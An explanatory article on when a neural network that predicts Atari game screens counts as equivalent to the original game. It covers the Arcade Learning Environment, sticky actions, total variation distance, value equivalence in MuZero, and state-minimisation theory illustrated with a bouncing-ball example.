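# Judging a learned world model by its predictions: when a neural emulator is equivalent to the original game

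## An Atari game, its emulator and a neural copy

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. The environment can be a robot's workspace or a stretch of road, but much of the research uses video games, where play is easy to record and researchers can always check predictions against the real game. If a neural network can predict a game's next screen from earlier screens and the player's key presses, a person can play the network instead of the game. Such a network is a learned emulator, and the game it imitates is the original.

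The current use of "world model" in machine learning owes much to Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). They trained networks to imitate a car-racing game and a level of the shooter Doom, and trained a game-playing program inside the Doom imitation. People now apply the term to very different systems. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. For games, the narrow sense given above is enough.

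The standard tests use games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. These games are simple enough to allow a complete description of the machine that runs them, but varied enough that predicting them is not trivial.

### The console

Atari sold the 2600 for more than a decade, and programmers wrote over 500 games for it. According to *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), the console has a 1.19 MHz processor, 128 bytes (1,024 bits) of working memory, or RAM, and cartridges that typically hold 2 to 4 kilobytes of program. It produces 60 screens a second, each 210 pixels high and 160 wide, with a palette of 128 colours. The joystick has three positions on each of two axes and one button, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible actions, including doing nothing.

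*Entombed* (Aycock and Copplestone, 2018), which reverse engineers a maze game of that name, describes the three chips that do nearly all the console's work. The 6507 processor executes the program, the RIOT chip holds the RAM, and the TIA chip generates the television signal. The console has no frame buffer, the memory where most computers store a finished picture for display, so the game program has to load the TIA with the right values for each line of the picture just before the television's electron beam draws it. The program has 76 processor cycles per line to do this. The console also has no built-in software, so every instruction comes from the cartridge.

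An Atari game is convenient to predict because what happens next depends on a cartridge that never changes, 128 bytes of RAM and the player's controls. One screen, at 7 bits per pixel, takes up 235,200 bits, about 230 times the size of the RAM. Most of the picture is redundant, since the program computes every pixel from the RAM and the cartridge. The picture is also incomplete, because a game can keep values in RAM that never appear on the screen.

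### The original is already a copy

Research on Atari games seldom uses a physical console. Hobbyists who wanted to play without the hardware wrote software emulators such as Stella, and Bellemare and colleagues built the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) on top of Stella (Farebrother and Castro, 2024, *CALE*). ALE takes an action from an agent (any program that chooses actions), passes it to Stella and returns the next screen, the change in score and a signal when the game is over. It can run at up to 6,000 frames a second. It can also save and restore the emulator's full state, so a researcher can return to an exact moment and try a different action.

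So the "original" in this research is itself a hand-written program that imitates a console, and it differs from the game people played at home in ways that matter to an observer. Game programmers often drew an object only on every other frame. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out that the phosphors of a 1970s television faded slowly enough to hide the gaps. ALE delivers the raw frames, in which the object blinks on and off, so researchers commonly merge two successive frames to restore it. The controls also differ. Pong on the console used a paddle, a wheel that the player turned by hand, whereas ALE converts "left" and "right" commands into fixed increments of an imaginary wheel. A neural network trained on ALE's recordings learns ALE's version of the game, so even perfect agreement with that version would be no evidence that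 the network matches the 1977 hardware.

### Acting every fourth frame

An agent that chose an action on every frame would make 60 decisions a second, and Bellemare and colleagues calculate that one second of play would then have 18⁶⁰, or about 10⁷⁵, possible action sequences. Researchers reduce this number with frame skipping, in which the emulator repeats each action for a fixed number of frames before the agent chooses again. Bellemare and colleagues let their agents act every five frames. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) used four frames, which became the usual choice and gives 15 decisions a second.

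Usually little is lost. In *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games*, Nelson (2021) counted how many distinct new situations a player can reach from a given one in a single frame. Pong offers six actions, but the average was about 1.06 over the first million situations reachable from the start. Input has no effect for long stretches of a game, and different inputs often lead to the same situation. Nelson concedes that an average can hide the few frames on which a quick reaction decides the point.

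Frame skipping can also change what the agent sees. The lasers in Space Invaders blink, so an agent that receives only every fourth frame can miss them every time. Mnih and colleagues therefore had to use every third frame for that game.

*Go-Explore* (2019) distinguishes "game frames", which the emulator produces, from "training frames", which the agent receives and acts on, and warns that published counts often don't specify which kind of frame they refer to. With a frame skip of four, a 100-step prediction covers 400 game frames, a little under seven seconds of play.

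### Determinism and sticky actions

The 2600 had no source of randomness, so a game started from the same state, with the same actions entered on the same frames, plays out the same way. Some games still look random to the player. Entombed builds its mazes with a pseudo-random number generator, which does ordinary arithmetic on stored values. The mazes are unpredictable to the player only because those values are not on the screen.

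Determinism lets agents succeed by memorization. Machado and colleagues describe the Brute, a program that stores every sequence of play it has tried and repeats the best one found so far. It can score well in some games without learning anything that would still work after a small disturbance. A learned emulator could also rely on memorization. A lookup table of recorded games would reproduce those recordings perfectly but could not predict what happens when a player does something new.

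The remedy that Machado and colleagues proposed is sticky actions. On each frame, with probability ς (they used 0.25), the environment ignores the agent's new choice and repeats whatever action it carried out on the frame before:

- with probability 1 − ς, the executed action is the one the agent has just chosen;
- with probability ς, it is the previously executed action.

Once the new action has taken effect, repeating the last action is the same as obeying the agent. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page, part of ALE's official documentation, lists a repeat probability of 25% and a frame skip of four as the current defaults. With these settings, the chance that a decision has no effect on any of its four frames is 0.25⁴, or one in 256. Nearly every decision therefore takes effect, but sometimes a frame or two late, which is enough to disrupt a memorised sequence.

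Sticky actions randomise which command reaches the console but don't change the console's rules. The same play so far, followed by the same key press, can then lead to different next screens, so a faithful copy of the game has to reproduce the probability of each screen as well as the screens themselves.

Even without sticky actions, ALE has not always been deterministic in practice, though in principle it should be. Nelson counted reachable situations with two search methods that should have agreed exactly, but they disagreed on 10 of 103 games, even though the software already included a patch for the problem. A careful tester would therefore check that repeated runs of the original game match each other before attributing a mismatch to the neural copy.

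### Pong and the vocabulary of prediction

According to the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, the player in ALE's version of Pong controls the right paddle, a computer opponent controls the left, and each tries to get the ball past the other. The game is simple enough to illustrate all the terms needed to test a copy.

An **observation** is what the player or agent receives at one time step, here one screen. An **action** is what the player or agent does at that step. Pong has six actions: do nothing, press fire, move right, move left, move right while pressing fire, and move left while pressing fire.

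**Hidden state** is anything in the game that affects later observations but doesn't appear in the current one. A standard example, from Hausknecht and Stone's *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015), is that a Pong screen shows the ball's position but not its speed or direction. Two moments of play can therefore have identical screens but different next screens, because the ball is heading toward the player in one and away in the other. Hausknecht and Stone took the 128 bytes of RAM to be the game's full state. Nelson corrected this for the six games, including Pong, that use the paddle controller. In those games, what happens next also depends on the controller's current rotation, which is not in the RAM.

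A **history** is the sequence of observations and actions up to the present (first screen, first action, second screen and so on). It contains much of the information missing from a single screen. Two successive screens of Pong are normally enough to work out the ball's velocity. Among 49 games that earlier researchers had used, Hausknecht and Stone found none in which the last four screens left anything important hidden.

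Four frames do not always contain enough information to predict what happens next. *Simulated Policy Learning in Video Models* (Kaiser and Erhan, 2019) reports that a model with only four frames of input can fail when the ball in Pong leaves the picture for longer than that. In Space Invaders, the enemies move only after nine steps, according to *Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games* (Oh, Guo and colleagues, 2015), so four identical screens do not show when the next move is due. How much is hidden depends on how much history the observer keeps, so a fully deterministic machine looks partly random to a model with a short memory.

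### From predicting a screen to playing the prediction

A hand-written game runs a loop with two parts, which Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, set out with Doom as their example. The program updates the game's state, held in memory, according to the player's input, and then it renders that state as pixels. A next-frame predictor has neither part as such. It takes a history and returns probabilities for the next observation:

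P(next observation | observations so far, actions so far)

The network learns this from recorded play. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) describes a typical training method. The network receives the last few frames and actions and assigns probabilities to the possible next frames. It is then penalized by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the frame that came next. This penalty is near zero for a confident correct prediction and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Other designs, such as the network of Oh and colleagues, output a single predicted frame instead of probabilities.

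So far the network only makes predictions about existing recordings. It becomes playable when its output is fed back in as input. *MultiGen* (Po, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The system samples one frame from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the history, takes the next action and predicts again. Suppose a Pong predictor works from four screens, starting with four real ones. The player presses "left", and the network produces a fifth screen, which replaces the oldest one in the window. After four steps, the window contains only screens the network generated. No Pong program is running, so if the scoreboard still reads 3–2 a minute later, it is because the network has kept redrawing those digits from one screen to the next.

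A **rollout** is a multi-step prediction in which the model receives its own earlier predictions instead of real observations. (Some researchers, including Po and colleagues, also use the word for any recorded sequence of play.) The **horizon** is the number of steps a rollout runs before someone compares it with the original or resets it to real screens. Systems built on this loop are also called "neural game engines", as in the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), and they now extend well beyond Atari.

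### Two questions

Ha and Schmidhuber reasoned that a world model can replace the actual environment if it is "sufficiently accurate for its purpose" and complete enough for the problem. This leaves open how accurate the model must be for a given purpose, and therefore when a neural copy counts as the same game for a given observer.

Whether a copy is equivalent to the original game depends on what the observer receives. ALE can deliver a colour picture, a greyscale picture or the 128 bytes of RAM, and some agents play from the RAM, including those in *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016). A copy of Pong that outputs flawless greyscale pictures might be the same game for an agent that receives greyscale. It is not the same for a person watching in colour, and an agent that plays from the RAM could not use it. It also matters which frames the observer receives. A copy of Space Invaders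 that never drew a laser could look right to an agent that receives every fourth frame but wrong to one that receives every third.

The other question is what such sameness would show about understanding. The Physical Intelligence Team distinguishes two uses of the term "world model". In one, the model is a tool for understanding, and prediction is mainly a way to train and check it. In the other, the model is a tool for prediction, valued for the futures it generates. The team puts understanding first, arguing that a model can generate plausible futures while missing the hidden state and the causes behind them. In Pong, for example, a network that predicts the ball's path correctly must somehow use the ball's direction of travel, but it need not store that direction as the Atari program does, or in any form a programmer would recognise.

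## Deciding what counts as equivalent

Before testing whether a copy is the same game, a tester has to specify the observer for whom it should be the same. The sensory channel is the fixed mapping from the game's inner state to the observations that a given observer receives. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, writes it as Ω(o | s), the probability of observation o when the environment is in state s. For an agent that reads ALE's raw screen, each state always produces the same picture. A channel can also be noisy, as in one of Cifuentes's examples, where the observer sometimes receives a "fail" signal instead of the true state.

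The channel includes everything the observer receives, not only pictures. The agents of Mnih and colleagues also received the score, so a copy that drew every screen correctly but awarded the wrong points would differ from the original through their channel.

### The full definition

*Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) describes any system that takes actions and returns observations as an infinite table. Each row is a history, and each column is a "test", meaning a sequence of actions and a sequence of observations that might follow. Each entry is the probability of getting those observations if those actions are taken after that history. Singh and colleagues treat this table as the system itself, and count something as a model of the system only if it can generate the table exactly.

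Functional equivalence through a channel means that original and copy have the same table:

P_original(o₁ … oₖ | h, a₁ … aₖ) = P_copy(o₁ … oₖ | h, a₁ … aₖ)

This condition has to hold for every history h, number of steps k, sequence of actions a₁ … aₖ and sequence of observations o₁ … oₖ. It does not involve the 128 bytes of RAM or the weights of the neural network.

"Every history" here means every history that the original can produce. Each entry in the table is the probability of the history followed by the test, divided by the probability of the history alone. This is undefined for a history that cannot occur, because the divisor is zero. For example, if Pong never shows two balls, there is no correct continuation of a screen with two balls.

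Lumbreras, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *An Irreducible Quantum Advantage in Aligning World Models with Reality*, call a world model faithful if it gives the right probability for the next outcome after every history and action. This one-step definition is equivalent to one based on whole sequences, because multiplying the next-step probabilities along a sequence gives the probability of that sequence.

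The comparison has to include the history, though. Suppose each enemy in a shooting game is equally likely to enter from the left or the right, regardless of where earlier enemies came from. A copy picks the first side at random and then alternates. Half its enemies also come from each side, so a tester who only counted the enemies from each side would find nothing wrong. But after an enemy enters from the left, the probability that the next one does too is 1/2 in the original and 0 in the copy.

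### Versions a tester can use

Nobody can check an infinite table, and even one second of Atari play allows too many action sequences to try. Testers therefore have to weaken the definition, and they can do so in several ways at once.

Evaluators can limit the horizon and compare only sequences of up to H steps. A copy might then pass at 100 steps and fail at 101, for example because it omits an enemy that a long timer makes appear at step 101 in the original. Raising H never makes the two systems harder to tell apart, since a longer record contains the shorter one.

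Evaluators can also limit the players, and compare only what happens under the actions that a given set of people or programs would choose. Cryptographers use a similar limit. LibreTexts' *Indistinguishability* calls two programs indistinguishable if no program running in reasonable (polynomial) time has more than a negligible advantage in telling them apart. One of its examples is a guessing game. The first version draws a long random string and tells the caller whether a guess was right. The second version never draws a string and always says the guess was wrong. The two are not equivalent under the full definition, because a lucky guess would expose the difference, but no feasible caller should expect to make one. An Atari cartridge with a secret code of 20 joystick moves would be similar. There are about 10²⁵ sequences of that length, so a copy without the code would pass any test by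 players who don't know it, but a player who knows the code could expose the copy immediately.

Finally, testers can allow a tolerance. A toy system in *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) shows why this is often sensible. The system has five positions in a row. The "float" action moves it one position left or right at random, stopping at the ends, and the "reset" action sends it to the right-hand end. The observer sees a 1 if the system was already at that end when reset, and a 0 otherwise. The chance that a reset produces a 1 depends on the number of floats since the last reset. It is 1 after none, 0.5 after one or two, 0.375 after three or four, and keeps falling towards 0.2.

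A copy that keeps only a fixed number of recent steps cannot match this system exactly, because a long enough run of floats pushes the last reset out of its memory. But the error can be tiny. A copy that keeps 20 steps and predicts a probability of 0.2 whenever all 20 were floats is never off by more than 0.006.

More memory does not always help this much. Lumbreras and colleagues construct environments in which every model with a finite classical memory, however large, keeps misestimating future reward by at least a fixed amount on average along some possible course of events. A model with a single three-level quantum memory reproduces the same environments exactly. Atari games do not have this problem, since a finite machine already runs them.

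### Total variation and the best possible guess

A tolerance needs a measure of distance between probabilities. A common choice is total variation distance, or TV. For two distributions P and Q over the same possible observations, it is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where the sum runs over every possible observation x. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. It also equals the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. If the distance is 0.1, then no event, whether "the enemy enters from the left" or "the player loses a life within ten seconds", is more than ten percentage points likelier in one system than in the other.

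TV also has a direct meaning for an observer. Suppose a referee tosses a fair coin and shows the observer output from either the original or the copy, depending on the toss. The observer has to name the source. The best strategy is to name whichever system was more likely to produce what appeared, and this is right with probability ½ Σ max(P(x), Q(x)). The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them, and P and Q each sum to 1, so the total simplifies to

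probability of a correct guess = ½ + ½ TV(P, Q)

At a distance of 0 the observer can only toss a coin, and at a distance of 1 the observer is always right.

Now suppose the enemy enters from the left 50% of the time in the original and 60% of the time in the copy. The distance for one entry is ½ (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. The best way to tell the two apart from one entry is to guess "copy" if the enemy enters from the left and "original" if it enters from the right. This rule is correct for 60% of the copy's entries and 50% of the original's, or 55% overall, barely better than chance.

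The observer does better with more entries. If each entry is independent of the others, only the number of lefts matters. For a hundred entries, the best rule is to guess "copy" at 56 lefts or more. This rule identifies the original about 86% of the time and the copy about 82% of the time, so the observer is right in about 84% of cases. With ten entries the observer is right in 63% of cases, and reaching 99% takes roughly 530 entries. A casual player would probably never notice this copy's bias, but a researcher with a day of recorded play almost certainly would. The distance between the two records of a hundred entries is about 0.69, although the distance for each entry is still 0.1. A tolerance therefore means little unless the tester also states the length of record it applies to.

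For a single entry, the alternating copy's distance from the original is 0, so an observer can do no better than chance at telling them apart. For two entries, the original produces left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right with probability 1/4 each, while the copy produces only left-right and right-left, with probability 1/2 each. The distance is then 0.5, and the observer guesses correctly 75% of the time.

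When a player interacts with the game, the distributions to compare are over whole records of play, including the player's own actions. All the weaker versions then fit into one statement: for every player in the chosen set, the distributions of the player's H-step records with the original and with the copy differ by at most ε in total variation.

Without sticky actions, an Atari game always produces the same sequence of screens from a fixed start and a fixed sequence of actions. If the copy is deterministic too, the TV distance between them is either 0 or 1, and a single pixel in the wrong shade is enough to make it 1. This is because TV measures how reliably an ideal observer could detect a difference, regardless of how large the difference is. A tester who doesn't care about that pixel has to choose a channel that hides the difference.

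### Coarser channels

Suppose one observer receives the full record and another receives only something computed from it, such as a smaller picture. The second observer can never do better than the first at telling two systems apart, because the first could always compute the smaller picture and then make the guess the second would have made. This is the data-processing inequality. If f is the step that turns the full record into the reduced one, then

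TV(f(P), f(Q)) ≤ TV(P, Q)

The step can include random noise. If the screen goes blank at random for half of the enemy entries, the distance for one entry falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and the accuracy of the best guess falls from 55% to 52.5%. In the limiting case, which Cifuentes also considers, every state gives the same observation, so any two environments are equivalent.

If the emulator and the game are equivalent through a fine channel, they are therefore equivalent through every coarser one, but passing a test through a coarse channel gives no evidence about what that channel removed. The inequality also describes the best possible observer, and human raters, who fall well short of that, may spot a fault more easily in a simplified picture.

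The lasers in Space Invaders blink, so an agent that sees only every fourth frame can miss them entirely. For that agent, a copy of the game that never draws the lasers is equivalent to the original, provided they still destroy the player's ship when they hit it. A copy with no lasers at all is not equivalent, because the ship in the original sometimes explodes for no visible reason and the ship in this copy never does. The undrawn lasers are hidden state that affects what the agent sees later.

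At a frame skip of three, the copy that merely doesn't draw the lasers also fails. The data-processing inequality doesn't link this result to the one at skip four, because neither agent's view can be computed from the other's. At skip four the agent receives frames 4, 8 and 12, and at skip three it receives frames 3, 6 and 9. Both views can be computed from the full stream of 60 frames a second, so a copy that passes on the full stream would pass at both settings, but a pass at skip four doesn't establish whether the copy passes at skip three. Frame skip also changes how often the player can act, and so which sequences of actions the test includes.

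Equivalence can also depend on the colour and resolution in which a player sees the game. Mnih and colleagues converted each 210 × 160 colour screen to greyscale, shrank it to 110 × 84 pixels and cropped it to an 84 × 84 square that roughly covered the playing area. They cropped it only because their graphics software expected square images. The crop discards 26 of the 110 rows, nearly a quarter of the picture. A copy could draw anything in those rows, or swap two colours that become the same grey, and still be equivalent to the original for their agent. A person watching in colour would see both faults immediately.

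During training, they also counted every gain in points as +1 and every loss as −1. A copy of the game that gave the same score for every kind of alien would therefore have been equivalent for training the agent, even though the score it displayed would have been wrong.

Other agents receive different inputs. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), for example, describes an agent that receives the last eight frames in colour at 96 × 96 pixels. A copy that passed the test with four grey frames would need to be tested again with these inputs before anyone could call it equivalent for this agent.

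### When only reward and value matter

An agent that only wants a high score might not need the picture at all. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error to collect reward, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. Later rewards usually count for less, through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. One can compute values by repeating a step called the Bellman update. It takes any function v that assigns a number to each state, and replaces the number for state s with

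expected value of [reward now + γ × v(next state)]

where the expectation covers both the policy's choice of action and the environment's response.

In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues call two models value equivalent if they give the same Bellman updates for every policy in one chosen set and every function in another, even if the models differ in other ways. Suppose 50% of enemies enter from the left in the original game and 60% do in the copy. If every enemy is worth 10 points and the side it enters from has no later effect, the two are value equivalent. If enemies from the left are worth 10 points and enemies from the right 20, the expected score per enemy is 15 in the original and 14 in the copy, so the two are not value equivalent.

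Value equivalence is weaker than functional equivalence through a channel that carries only the score, because it compares only expectations and not whole distributions. A copy in which every enemy is worth exactly 15 points would match the original's average of 15, but someone watching the score could tell the two games apart after a single enemy.

The choice of policies and functions sets how strict the test is. An environment with ten states, two actions and known rewards has 180 free numbers in its transition probabilities. With two suitably different policies, each independent function after the first reduces the maximum number still free by 20, and with ten functions only the true model is left. Small networks are usually trained to make the recorded transitions as likely as possible, but this can miss a value-equivalent model even when the network could represent one. A limited network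 may do better to use its capacity on what affects the score.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) drops the arbitrary functions and requires only that the model give each policy its correct value. Many different models can then qualify, even if the test includes every possible policy. For example, a qualifying model can move background stars in any way if they never affect the score. Grimm and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal in a qualifying model is also optimal in the real environment. Testing only the policies that never randomise is enough for this guarantee, but leaving out even one of those can break it, because the missing policy might be the only optimal one.

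A model can even be more useful to a learner because it is less accurate. In *Should Models Be Accurate?*, Saleh, Martin and colleagues (2022) trained a model to generate the artificial experience that would most improve an agent's value estimates. In a small grid world whose rewards changed every 300 episodes, the agent learned more accurate values with this model than by replaying real experience that stayed valid across the changes. This is a good reason not to require equivalence from a model used only for training, but such a model shouldn't be called a copy of the game just because it helps an agent learn.

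The best-known system of this type is MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). One part of its network turns recent screens into a set of numbers, called the internal state. A second part predicts the next internal state and the reward from the current state and a candidate action. A third part estimates the value of the state and which actions look promising. In training, the model runs five steps forward along recorded play, and training reduces only its errors in reward, value and choice of action. The internal state need not contain enough information to redraw the screen. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such models as correct about value even where they are wrong about the full distribution of observations.

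MuZero is therefore a world model but not a learned emulator, because it doesn't generate a screen for a player to see. It still set a record for average performance across 57 Atari games, and in 42 of them it beat the previous best system, which used no model of the game. In Go, searching with the learned model worked as well as searching with the true rules, even with up to 10 seconds of search per move, compared with about 0.1 seconds in training. Extra search helped much less in Atari games, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model may be less accurate there.

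High scores don't establish that MuZero's model is value equivalent to the game. In *What Model Does MuZero Learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2024) tested this on Breakout and two simple control problems, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. They started from real states, ran the same sequences of actions through the model and the true environment, and compared the total rewards. When the actions came from the agent's own policy, the errors were close to zero over very short sequences but grew with length, even within the five or ten steps used in training. So the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected its training data.

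The model's predictions were worse for other policies. He and colleagues ranked every possible short sequence of actions by how likely the agent was to choose it, and found larger errors for less likely sequences. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agent learned later. The effect was less evident in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for different policies to earn different rewards.

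A planner can tolerate some error in its value estimates. Lumbreras and colleagues note that if the best action beats the runner-up by some margin, errors of less than half that margin cannot change the choice. MuZero's errors, however, did limit what its planning could achieve. MuZero normally searches among actions that its learned policy favours. When He and colleagues removed this guidance and had the search rely on the model's predicted rewards, it did far worse in Cart Pole than the same search with the true environment, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The learned policy had kept the search close to familiar play, where the model was most accurate.

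These results cover MuZero's training method, not every model that plans for reward. He and colleagues suggest that models trained to reconstruct observations might generalise better when data are scarce, because a screen gives the network much more to learn from than a score does.

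## Why the copy can work differently inside

Functional equivalence doesn't depend on how a system produces its table of probabilities, and many different mechanisms can produce the same table. A ball bouncing along four cells is an example small enough to check completely.

### Three machines for one bouncing ball

The cells are numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, and the screen shows only which cell the ball is in. The player has two actions. "Go" moves the ball one cell in its direction of travel, and the ball turns around at each wall, so repeating "Go" takes a ball from cell 1 to cells 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1 and so on. "Reverse" flips the ball's direction without moving it.

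The first machine works the way a programmer would probably write it. It stores the ball's position and direction. On "go", it checks whether the ball is facing a wall, turns it round if so, and then moves it one cell. On "reverse", it flips the direction.

The second machine stores only a counter, c, that runs from 0 to 5. To draw the screen, it looks up the cell in the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, so a counter of 0 gives cell 1, and counters of 1 and 5 both give cell 2. "Go" adds 1 to the counter, wrapping from 5 back to 0. "Reverse" replaces c with −c modulo 6, which swaps 1 with 5 and 2 with 4 and leaves 0 and 3 unchanged.

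The table pairs the states of the two machines. In entries with a slash, the first machine's new state comes before the slash and the new counter comes after it.

| Position and direction | Counter | Screen | "Go" leads to | "Reverse" leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, either way | 0 | 1 | 2, right / 1 | 1, either way / 0 |
| 2, right | 1 | 2 | 3, right / 2 | 2, left / 5 |
| 3, right | 2 | 3 | 4, either way / 3 | 3, left / 4 |
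| 4, either way | 3 | 4 | 3, left / 4 | 4, either way / 3 |
| 3, left | 4 | 3 | 2, left / 5 | 3, right / 2 |
| 2, left | 5 | 2 | 1, either way / 0 | 2, right / 1 |

Suppose both machines start in the same row. They show the same cell, and whichever action the player takes, both move to the same new row. They therefore stay in the same row after any number of actions, so no test can tell them apart. For example, if the player starts in cell 1 and presses go, go, reverse, go, go, the counter runs through 1, 2, 4, 5 and 0, and both machines show cells 2, 3, 3, 2 and 1.

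The machines differ by more than the names of their states, since the first has eight states and the second has six. When the ball is in cell 4, the first machine still records whether the ball faces left or right, although the next "go" leads to cell 3 either way. The second machine does not record a direction when the ball is at a wall. In the middle cells, someone inspecting it could work out the direction from the counter, where 1 and 2 mean rightward and 4 and 5 mean leftward.

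A third machine has the same counter plus one extra bit, which flips every time the player presses "reverse", giving it twelve states. The bit never affects the screen, so this machine also matches the other two exactly, and a player cannot tell whether the bit exists. An observer who could read the machine's memory would find it, but that observer has a different sensory channel from the player's.

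The mechanism matters when someone wants to change the game. To add a fifth cell to the first machine, a programmer only has to move one wall. In the second machine, the programmer has to make the counter run from 0 to 7 and add two entries to the list. The machines' equivalence applies only to the unmodified game.

### States as classes of histories

In a 1956 paper on experiments with sequential machines, the mathematician Edward F. Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about a sealed machine by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs. A Moore machine has a finite number of states, each input moves it from one state to another, and its output depends only on its current state. Two states are indistinguishable if every sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both.

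To find the indistinguishable states, we first group the eight states of the position-and-direction machine by the cell they show, which gives four pairs. We then split any pair whose members go to different groups under the same action. In cell 2, "go" leads to cell 3 if the ball faces right and to cell 1 if it faces left, so this pair splits. The pair for cell 3 splits in the same way. At the walls, both members always go to the same group, so those pairs stay together. This leaves six groups, and no further check splits them. They match the six values of the counter one to one, so the counter machine is the smallest one that can reproduce this game.

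Moore's definition begins with a machine and its states, whereas John Myhill and Anil Nerode began with histories. They used a simpler kind of machine that gives only a yes or no answer at the end of a sequence of inputs. Rabin and Scott also adopted it in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*. For the ball, the question could be "Is it in cell 1?" Two sequences of actions belong to the same class if adding the same continuation to each always gives the same answer for both.

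Starting from cell 1, "go, go, reverse" and four presses of "go" belong to the same class, because the same presses afterwards always give the same results. One press of "go" and five presses both put the ball in cell 2, but they belong to different classes, because the next "go" moves the ball to cell 3 after one press and to cell 1 after five. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a finite machine can answer the question if and only if the number of classes is finite, and the smallest such machine has exactly one state per class. The question about cell 1 has six classes.

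On this view, a state is a class of histories that have the same possible futures. The definition doesn't refer to a position, a counter or any other part of a mechanism. The idea also works for games that involve chance. *What Is a Macrostate?* describes the version used in computational mechanics, where two histories belong to the same "causal state" if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow.

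### States as predictions

A state can also be defined by its predictions. Littman and colleagues proposed representing a system's state as the probabilities of a few tests like those in the columns of Singh and colleagues' table. These probabilities form a predictive state representation if they are enough to work out the probability of every other test.

A fourth machine could reproduce the game perfectly while storing only two predictions about the ball: the cell the screen would show after "reverse" and the cell it would show after "go". When the ball is in cell 2, this pair is (2, 3) if the ball is moving right and (2, 1) if it is moving left. If the pair is (a, b) and the player presses "go", the ball moves to cell b. The next "go" would move it the same distance in the same direction, to 2b − a, unless that is beyond a wall, in which case it would return to a. So (2, 3) becomes (3,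 4), and (3, 4) becomes (4, 3). A similar rule updates the pair after "reverse".

Littman and colleagues also need only two tests for their float/reset system, in which a piece drifts randomly among five positions. The tests are "reset now and see a 1" and "float once, then reset and see a 1". Their probabilities are consecutive terms in the sequence 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.375, 0.375, .... No pair recurs before the next reset, so the current pair determines the next one. A copy could instead store the number of floats since the last reset, or five probabilities, one for each position where the piece might be. All three designs give the same predictions.

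Updating the two-number version requires a nonlinear rule, which may be hard to learn. Littman and colleagues therefore focused on a linear version, in which the probability of every test is a fixed weighted sum of the probabilities on the list. They proved that if a model with n hidden states can describe an environment, a list of at most n tests is enough. For float/reset, their method finds five tests, the same as the number of positions.

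Their paper left open how well a program could learn such a representation from data. *Generative sequence modeling for infinite memory processes via predictive states* (2026) trains a recurrent neural network, which updates a running summary at each step, to do this for sequences without actions. Networks can also develop a similar representation without being trained to. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, only to predict the next symbol. The networks' internal activity encoded how probable each hidden state of the process generating the data was. These probabilities carry information about the whole future, including differences that don't affect the next symbol.

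### What the copy has to keep apart

A copy is free to choose its mechanism, but there is a limit. Let m(h) be everything the copy carries forward after history h, including any recent screens it keeps as input. Its later predictions can depend only on m(h) and on the player's later actions. So if two histories leave it with the same m(h), it will predict the same futures for both. If the original's futures differ, the copy must be wrong about at least one of them. In symbols, a functionally equivalent copy has to satisfy

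m(h₁) = m(h₂) ⇒ P(future | h₁, actions) = P(future | h₂, actions)

for every possible future and every sequence of actions.

A copy of the bouncing ball that stored only the current cell would break this rule. With the ball in cell 2, the copy would have no record of whether the ball came from cell 1 or cell 3. It could predict cells 1 and 3 with equal probability, but in the original the ball's next cell is certain.

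Splitting a class does not make predictions worse. The third machine splits classes with its extra bit, and the first does so at the walls. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) proved that, for processes without actions, any set of states that predicts as well as possible either matches the causal states or subdivides them. If it is also as compact as the causal states, the two match one to one. Histories with probability zero are the only exception. Two perfect copies with the smallest possible memory would therefore draw the same distinctions, though they might store them in completely different forms.

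A difference between two histories may take a long time to show. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which bases tests of learned models on the Myhill–Nerode classes, illustrates this with a variant of Connect-4. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and the only rule is that nobody may play in a full column. In one example, two different boards allow exactly the same next moves, and the shortest sequence that is legal on one but not on the other has four moves. About 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both. An equivalent copy still has to keep track of which board it has, because some sequences are legal on only one of them.

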